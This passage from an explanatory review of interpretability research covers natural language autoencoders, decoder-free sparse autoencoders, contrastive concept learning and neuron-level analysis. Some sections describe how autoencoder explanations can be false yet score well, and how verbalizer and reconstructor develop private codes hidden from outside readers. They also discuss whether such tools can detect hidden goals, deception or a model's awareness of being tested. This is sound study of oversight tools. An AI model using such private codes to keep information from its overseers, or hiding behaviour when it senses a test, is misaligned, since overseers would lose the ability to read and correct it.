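The reconstruction of every activation stays the same, so every reconstruction score does too. But a person reading the new explanations would conclude that French texts were German. Even a perfect score can't guarantee that the words have their normal meanings. Similarly, a numerical code can be rotated without affecting the reconstruction.

The proof doesn't show that training produces such swaps. The warm start teaches the verbalizer ordinary English, and the KL penalty discourages it from starting to write "German" for "French". So only the summaries and the penalty push the words toward their usual meanings, and the reconstruction score can't show whether the words have kept them.

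Denamganaï then tested what a reader can learn from real explanations. For about 95 conversations with each of two models, a language model wrote short true statements about the conversation and up to eight altered versions of each, with one or two claims changed. A judge read the NLA's explanation and picked the statement it supported. Some statements are easy to pick without any evidence, so the judge also took the test with an explanation from a different conversation. For Qwen2.5-7B, the judge scored 0.563 with the mismatched explanation and 0.615 with the correct one, which closed only 12% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. For Gemma-3-12B, the correct explanation closed about a quarter of the gap. A judge that read the conversation itself was almost always right.

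The judge did much better when the rivals were true statements about other conversations, scoring 0.857 for Qwen. The explanations are good enough to identify the right conversation, but not to determine what happened in it. However, each explanation describes a single activation near the end of the conversation, and a linear probe on that activation did barely better than the explanations, so the activation may not have contained many of the details.

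A second test was designed to avoid this difficulty. Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and a separate run without it showed whether the hint had changed the answer. This can't be determined from the conversation alone, but a linear probe could detect it in the activation. The verbalizer's explanations never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little information about whether it had changed the answer. The verbalizer therefore left out something important about the model's processing that the activation contained.

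### How false can an explanation be?

Zhang and Turner tested the effect of a false warm start. They trained one NLA on Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way. For another, they told Claude to write warm-start summaries that were related to the text but entirely untrue. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many of the verbalizers' claims were plausible, meaning true of the source text.

| Warm start | Explained variance before reinforcement learning | Explained variance at the end | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims at the end |
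|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The false start made reconstruction much worse at first, but reinforcement learning removed almost all of that deficit without making the explanations much more truthful. The two NLAs differ by only 0.02 in explained variance, even though one makes about ten times as many plausible claims as the other.

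Zhang and Turner suggest two reasons. First, a few accurate fragments may be enough for reconstruction. Even when Claude was told to lie, it usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the final passage of each summary, which covers the last token, still reached 0.67. Second, the false claims may follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent one kind of detail for recipes and another for legal texts, the reconstructor can learn the difference even if none of the details are true.

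Training does remove some falsehoods. In another run, Zhang and Turner ended every summary with a demand that Carthage be destroyed. The verbalizer dropped this sentence within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, presumably because it used up limited space and was the same for every activation, not because it was false.

These experiments used one fairly small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's released setup. A much larger share of the claims from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA are true, although it explains less of the variance (0.61). Claim accuracy may therefore improve with stronger models, but comparing their explained variance would not show the improvement.

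*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) replaced specific claims in the text from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B with false alternatives, one at a time, and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. It worsened by more than a small threshold for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. Paraphrasing the text also did little harm to the reconstruction, but masking the content words ruined it, so the reconstruction seems to rely on the general subject of the text.

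The 2% is a lower bound, because the test misses some claims that matter. In a related check, the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Even if it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true figure would be below 10%. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than the general subject. As in Denamganaï's first test, the verbalizer often had few specifics to draw on but still wrote specific claims.

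### Private conventions

The verbalizer and reconstructor might also develop a code of their own, in which certain words carry information that an outside reader can't see. This has a well-known precedent in CycleGAN, which translates images into another style and back again, with a loss that penalises any difference between the original and the result. Its designers hoped the translated image would visibly contain the information needed to recover the original. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) showed that the network instead hid information about the original in a faint, high-frequency pattern that people could barely see, which let it recover the original from a translation that looked realistic.

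Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in NLAs by paraphrasing the explanations, translating them into French, or shuffling their passages. Explained variance fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. This is good evidence against a code in the word order or exact phrasing. But a faithful translation keeps false claims, so the test can't rule out a code made of false facts. For example, if an invented surname always accompanied a certain kind of activation, it would survive translation.

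Dingeto found codes of this kind in small NLAs trained on synthetic texts, where the true content of every activation was known, and they appeared in all five runs with standard training. In one scenario, a code used the slot for a fact that the target model had not yet read, so the verbalizer's words couldn't have described the activation. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately, the share of claims in the coded slots that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their effect, which suggests the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

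Denamganaï made a similar swap with the released NLAs for Qwen and Gemma, using each model's reconstructor to compare the other's explanations with the true and false statements. On Qwen's explanations, Gemma's reconstructor did as well as Qwen's own, so there was no sign of a private convention. On Gemma's explanations, Gemma's own reconstructor closed 12 percentage points more of the gap than Qwen's, but only when the true statements kept their original wording. When Denamganaï paraphrased them, Qwen's reconstructor did better. A private convention may therefore make Gemma's explanations somewhat harder for outsiders to read, but it doesn't explain why both NLAs fail to separate true statements from close rivals.

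### Can independent checks make up for this?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat a good reconstruction as proof that an explanation is true. They recommend reading the explanations for recurring themes and testing those themes as hypotheses by other means. On this view, an NLA can be useful even if most of its claims are false, as long as it suggests good ideas and checking them doesn't take too much work.

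The language-switching case is the best example. The explanations suggested a specific fault in the training data, and the researchers found it. They argue that a method that only answers questions would have been less helpful, because nobody would have known to ask whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker. An unprompted mention of Russian is also stronger evidence than a "yes" to a leading question. But successful case studies don't show how many other themes turned out to be false leads, and that number determines how much checking the method requires.

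Šekrst and Geld accept this defence for ordinary behaviour, but they worry that independent checks are hardest to find for the hidden goals and strategic deception that NLAs are meant to detect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their measure of whether a model recognises an evaluation. It rose and fell as expected when they compared tests with real use, steered the model's activations and made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a model that only registered artificial-looking prompts would give the same results, so the checks don't establish that the model believes it is being tested.

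They suggest applying the rabbit-and-mouse method to individual claims. A researcher would edit one claim about the activation's role and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction stayed the same, the score would not support the claim. If it changed, the researcher could steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changed as the claim predicts. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because steering worked only about half the time even for the rhyme.

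## Can concepts be tied to the data without a decoder?

A decoder adds parameters to train, and its reconstruction error can't confirm what any single latent means. Some researchers have therefore tried to learn concepts without one, but they need another way to do what the decoder does during training.

### What a decoder does during training

A decoder rules out a constant code, because such a code would leave the full variance of the data as error. It also discourages dead latents. If a latent responds less to some property, inputs with that property are reconstructed less accurately, and training to reduce the error strengthens the response again. This works only while the latent activates on some inputs. Once it is zero on every input, an ordinary training step changes neither its encoder weights nor its atom, so Bussmann and colleagues added a separate term to revive dead latents.

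Duplicate latents waste capacity in a model with a decoder, because a second copy of an atom can't lower the reconstruction error, while a different atom might. Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, adds that an L1 penalty suppresses the spare copy. However, the penalty alone doesn't favor using one copy over both. If two latents share an atom and the input needs two units of it, the codes (2, 0) and (1, 1) have the same reconstruction and the same L1 penalty. A TopK limit is stricter, because (1, 1) uses two of the k places.

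Other training terms can rule out constant codes and dead latents by requiring every latent to vary, and can discourage duplicates by penalising correlations between latents. But a decoder also measures how much of the data the code has kept. Penalties on variance and correlation use only the code, so they can't detect a property missing from it. Suppose the data have two independent properties, a and b, and a is −1, 0 or 1 equally often. Latents that record a and a² both vary and are uncorrelated, yet the code contains nothing about b.

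### A sparse autoencoder with no decoder

Oursland's encoder is a single linear layer that sets negative numbers to zero:

d = ReLU(Wx + b)

Each number represents the distance between the input and one component of the data, such as a typical way of writing a 7. A smaller number therefore means a better match, the reverse of the usual convention for latents. The loss is

−log Σ exp(−dⱼ) − λ₁ Σ log Var(dⱼ) + λ₂ ‖Corr(d) − I‖²

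The first term is low if at least one component is close to the input. Its derivative with respect to dⱼ is

exp(−dⱼ) / Σ exp(−dₖ)

which is the component's "responsibility", its share in explaining the input. With distances of 0, 1 and 2, the responsibilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so training pulls hardest on the component that already fits best. Classical mixture models learn in a similar way, by alternating between assigning inputs to components and updating the components.

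The first term alone is lowest when every distance is zero for every input, which makes the code constant. The second term prevents this, because −log Var(dⱼ) grows without limit as a latent's variance approaches zero. The third term is zero when no two latents are correlated. Oursland derived both penalties from the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, a term in Gaussian mixture models that stops components from shrinking to a point.

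An experiment with 64 latents on MNIST tested what each term does. Redundancy here is the value of ‖Corr(d) − I‖².

| Terms in the loss | Dead latents | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| First term only | 64 of 64 | – |
| First term and variance | 0 | 1,875 |
| All three | 0 | 29 |
| Variance and correlation only | 0 | 28 |

If all 64 latents were perfectly correlated, redundancy would be 4,032, so a value of 1,875 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.68, and 29 to about 0.08. The penalties clearly work, but they also work without the first term. Since this experiment didn't measure how useful the latents were either, it is hard to say what the first term contributes.

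Oursland then compared the full model with an ordinary SAE of the same width. A linear classifier recognised 93.4% of digits from the decoder-free latents, 90.3% from the SAE's latents and about 92% from the raw pixels. The decoder-free encoder's weights looked like whole digits, while the SAE encoder's weights looked mostly like noise. However, the SAE was a weak baseline, because half its latents were active on an average image and Oursland had not tuned its penalty. Comparing encoder weights also puts the SAE at a disadvantage, because an SAE's concepts are usually visible in its atoms.

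The sparsity result is doubtful too. A distance of zero means the best possible match, and on an average image about 47 of the 64 distances were zero, so about 47 components matched equally well. Oursland counts the other 17 as the active latents. The responsibilities had an average entropy of 3.85, which is what an even split among 47 components would give. The model apparently doesn't single out a few components that explain each digit, as a mixture model should.

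The loss is a poor guide to quality. One training method reached a loss of −1,420 and another −967, with almost the same classification accuracy. Oursland leaves the reason open, but one possibility is that scaling up W and b lowers the loss. Doubling them leaves the correlations and the zeros unchanged and hardly affects the first term, but it quadruples every variance. With 64 latents and λ₁ = 1, this lowers the loss by 64 × log 4, or about 89. Training can repeat the doubling indefinitely, whereas a reconstruction error at least has a lowest value with a clear meaning.

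Oursland used the transpose of W as a decoder to estimate how much information the code had kept. The squared error was 0.143, compared with 0.026 for the SAE. Because this decoder was untrained, its error probably overstates how much information was lost, and training a decoder on the finished code would be a fairer check. The method has been tried only on MNIST, so its value for language models is unknown.

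### Contrastive losses in image classifiers

In *C-SENN*, Sawada and Namamura (2022) wanted to use a self-explaining image classifier on driving scenes. The original such network, SENN, couldn't run on them because its decoder needs many parameters and its stability loss needs derivatives with respect to every pixel. An earlier version of their network had already replaced the decoder with a small discriminator, which judges whether a set of concepts and a set of image features come from the same image.

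C-SENN replaces the discriminator with two other losses. A supervised contrastive loss makes the concepts similar for images that call for the same driving action and dissimilar for the rest. The other loss, called Barlow Twins, compares each image with a copy in which noise hides everything outside the detected objects. If Rⱼₖ is the similarity between concept j in the originals and concept k in the copies, the loss is

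Σ (1 − Rⱼⱼ)² + λ Σ Rⱼₖ²

where the second sum covers pairs of different concepts. The first part keeps a concept the same when the background disappears, and the second discourages duplicates.

C-SENN's average F1 score for four driving actions was 0.618, compared with 0.539 for the discriminator version and 0.610 for a concept bottleneck model trained on human concept labels. One of C-SENN's concepts focused on traffic lights, but its concepts correlated little with the 21 human labels in the dataset. Sawada and Nakamura suggest that the low correlation could lead to new insights, but they judged the concepts from heat maps of example images, so it could equally mean that many of the concepts have no simple description. The experiment doesn't compare contrastive learning with reconstruction, because the original SENN couldn't run.

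In 2023, Wang, Li and colleagues made that comparison in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*. Their network, BotCL, represents an image by concept values that training pushes towards 0 or 1. They trained one version with a decoder and another with a contrastive loss. For the contrastive loss, they rescale each code to run from −1 to 1 and multiply two codes together element by element. The sum of the products, u, is high when the codes agree. The loss is

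−log σ(u) for images of the same class

−log(1 − σ(u)) for images of different classes

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). With four concepts, two images of the same class have u = 4 and a loss of 0.02 if their codes are identical. If two of the concepts differ, u = 0 and the loss is 0.69.

The table gives classification accuracy. The synthetic images contain simple shapes in random places.

| Network | Bird photographs | ImageNet, 200 classes | MNIST | Synthetic shapes |
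|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENN | 64.2% | 67.3% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| BotCL with a decoder | 69.3% | 72.0% | 98.3% | 78.5% |
| BotCL with a contrastive loss | 74.0% | 79.5% | 98.0% | 99.8% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reconstruction helps only when concepts have predictable positions. A 7 in MNIST almost always has its sharp angle at the top right, so a decoder that receives only "angle present" can draw the angle in the right place. It can't do this for a bird's wing, whose position varies. This explains BotCL's results, but SENN also has a decoder and scored 98.4% on the synthetic shapes. The problem is probably combining a decoder with nearly on/off concepts, which can encode little about position.

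The comparison also covers only accuracy. A user study with bird photographs tested the contrastive version but not the version with a decoder. People found something consistent in the contrastive version's concepts in 87% of responses, compared with 95% for concepts marked by hand. On the synthetic shapes, the contrastive concepts covered the shapes they were meant to represent but often covered others too.

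Both contrastive losses use the labels of the classification task, so neither requires the code to contain information beyond the class. BotCL's loss, for example, would be low if the code only identified the class. If two photographs show birds of the same species, one flying and one perched, the loss pushes their codes together and discourages a concept for flight. The concepts may still explain the classifier's decision well, but a property missing from the code is no evidence that the image lacks it.

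### Predicting one code from another

Joint embedding doesn't need class labels. It takes two views of the same input, such as two crops of a photograph, and trains an encoder so that their codes match or one predicts the other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social-JEPA*, describe the predictive form, in which f is the encoder and p is a small predictor:

‖p(f(x₁)) − f(x₂)‖²

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two views, and each training step treats the second code as fixed. The model never rebuilds the input. A constant code would make this loss zero, so joint embedding needs a way to prevent this collapse. Some methods penalise low variance and correlated latents, much as Oursland does, while others, such as BYOL and DINO, rely on the design of the training process.

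Van Assel and colleagues analysed a linear version that minimises the average of ‖Wx₁ − Wx₂‖² while requiring the average of (Wx₁)(Wx₁)ᵀ to equal the identity matrix. This constraint makes all the latents equally large and stops them from duplicating each other. They compared this method with a linear autoencoder that rebuilds the original input from an altered view.

In their model, the data has relevant components and irrelevant ones, which are noise. The alterations that create the views add more noise, partly in the same directions as the irrelevant components. α is the strength of this matching noise relative to the noise already in the data. The theorem concerns how large α must be for an encoder with unlimited data to discard the irrelevant components.

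Suppose the data have two coordinates, a relevant one with variance 1 and an irrelevant one with variance v, and the code can store only one number. The alterations add noise with variance 1 to the relevant coordinate and α²v to the irrelevant one. An autoencoder stores the coordinate from which it can recover more variance, while joint embedding selects the one that keeps a larger share of its variance across views.

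| | Relevant coordinate | Irrelevant coordinate | The relevant one wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1/2 | v/(1 + α²) | α² > 2v − 1 |
| Joint embedding | 1/2 | 1/(1 + α²) | α² > 1 |

If v = 9, reconstruction requires α² to exceed 17, whereas joint embedding requires it to exceed only 1. If v = 0.25, reconstruction picks the relevant coordinate without any matching noise, but joint embedding still requires α² to exceed 1. The requirements are the same at v = 1, where the irrelevant coordinate varies as much as the relevant one.

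For the general theorem, let sᵢ be the variance of relevant component i, and tᵢ the variance of the noise that the alterations add to it. The boundary is

T = min[sᵢ²/(sᵢ + tᵢ)] / min[sᵢ/(sᵢ + tᵢ)]

Reconstruction needs less matching noise than joint embedding if every irrelevant component has a variance below T, and more if every one has a variance above T. The theorem doesn't cover cases where some variances are below T and others are above it. It also shows that a larger dataset can't make up for too little matching noise in either method, although it can in supervised learning.

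This refines Balestriero and LeCun's finding that pixel reconstruction favours high-variance detail. It also fits tests on deep networks, in which Van Assel and colleagues corrupted ImageNet photographs in three ways and trained linear classifiers on the codes. Between the mildest and the most severe corruption, accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% for a masked autoencoder, 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL. The methods also differ in how they create views, so the decoder may not be the only cause.

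Joint embedding doesn't give each latent a unique meaning either. In the linear version, any rotation of the code has the same loss and still satisfies the constraint. In the predictive form, a perfect encoder f can be replaced by Af for any invertible matrix A, because the predictor can undo A, make its prediction and apply A again. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained separately on different viewpoints of the same scenes learned codes that an approximately linear map could translate into each other. The codes therefore contained much of the same information but divided it differently among latents.

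The code is also incomplete by design, because the loss encourages the encoder to discard whatever differs between the views. If the alterations change an image's colours, the code may lose colour entirely without increasing the loss. This helps with recognising objects whose colour doesn't matter, but it is a drawback for finding concepts nobody has thought of, because whoever chooses the alterations decides beforehand what is irrelevant.

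### Studying the network's own neurons

Researchers could also try to explain a trained network by studying its neurons directly, without a learned code. The usual objection is that many neurons each respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for this.

Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. One famous neuron responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. In another well-known example, the network seemed to store a car feature across several dog neurons, but Cammarata found that no later neuron used the combination. Cammarata also retrained the network with modern changes to its architecture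 and found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, without adding neurons or training data.

For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activity) have one main job and 2–4% are not yet understood. The estimate depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata regards this as a single concept growing into related ones, but another researcher could count two. Cammarata warns against relying on the exact figure.

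The following month, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reported tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model processes each token with only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or a dominant one, although some had several unrelated roles.

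They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. A judge given only the description could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison because a description of the general topic is often enough, as Denamganaï's tests of natural language autoencoders showed. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its activity with values predicted from its description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

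The sparsity result may not extend to other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. So a larger model may have a sparser code and still require a much longer explanation for each token. Tigges and colleagues also left out an expert that processes every token. Including its neurons raises the share of active neurons the same model needed from 7.8% to about 12%, which is still fairly sparse.

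The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that the main purpose of interpretability is to anticipate unexpected behaviour, and proposes repeating the tests on nonsense, attempts to bypass safety training, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron's description could be accurate on ordinary text but fail on these inputs.

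*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

There is some evidence that describing each neuron separately can miss concepts, even in InceptionV1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used SAEs to find detectors for curves at angles that no single neuron had seemed to cover.

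Neurons are part of the network's own computation, so they can't omit information in the way a learned code can. Descriptions of the neurons can still omit information, and the test that repaired 73% of the damage covered only one neuron at a time. To check the descriptions as a whole, researchers would need a reconstruction test that uses the descriptions as the code. They would replace all the neurons' activations at once with values predicted from the descriptions, then measure how much worse the model became.
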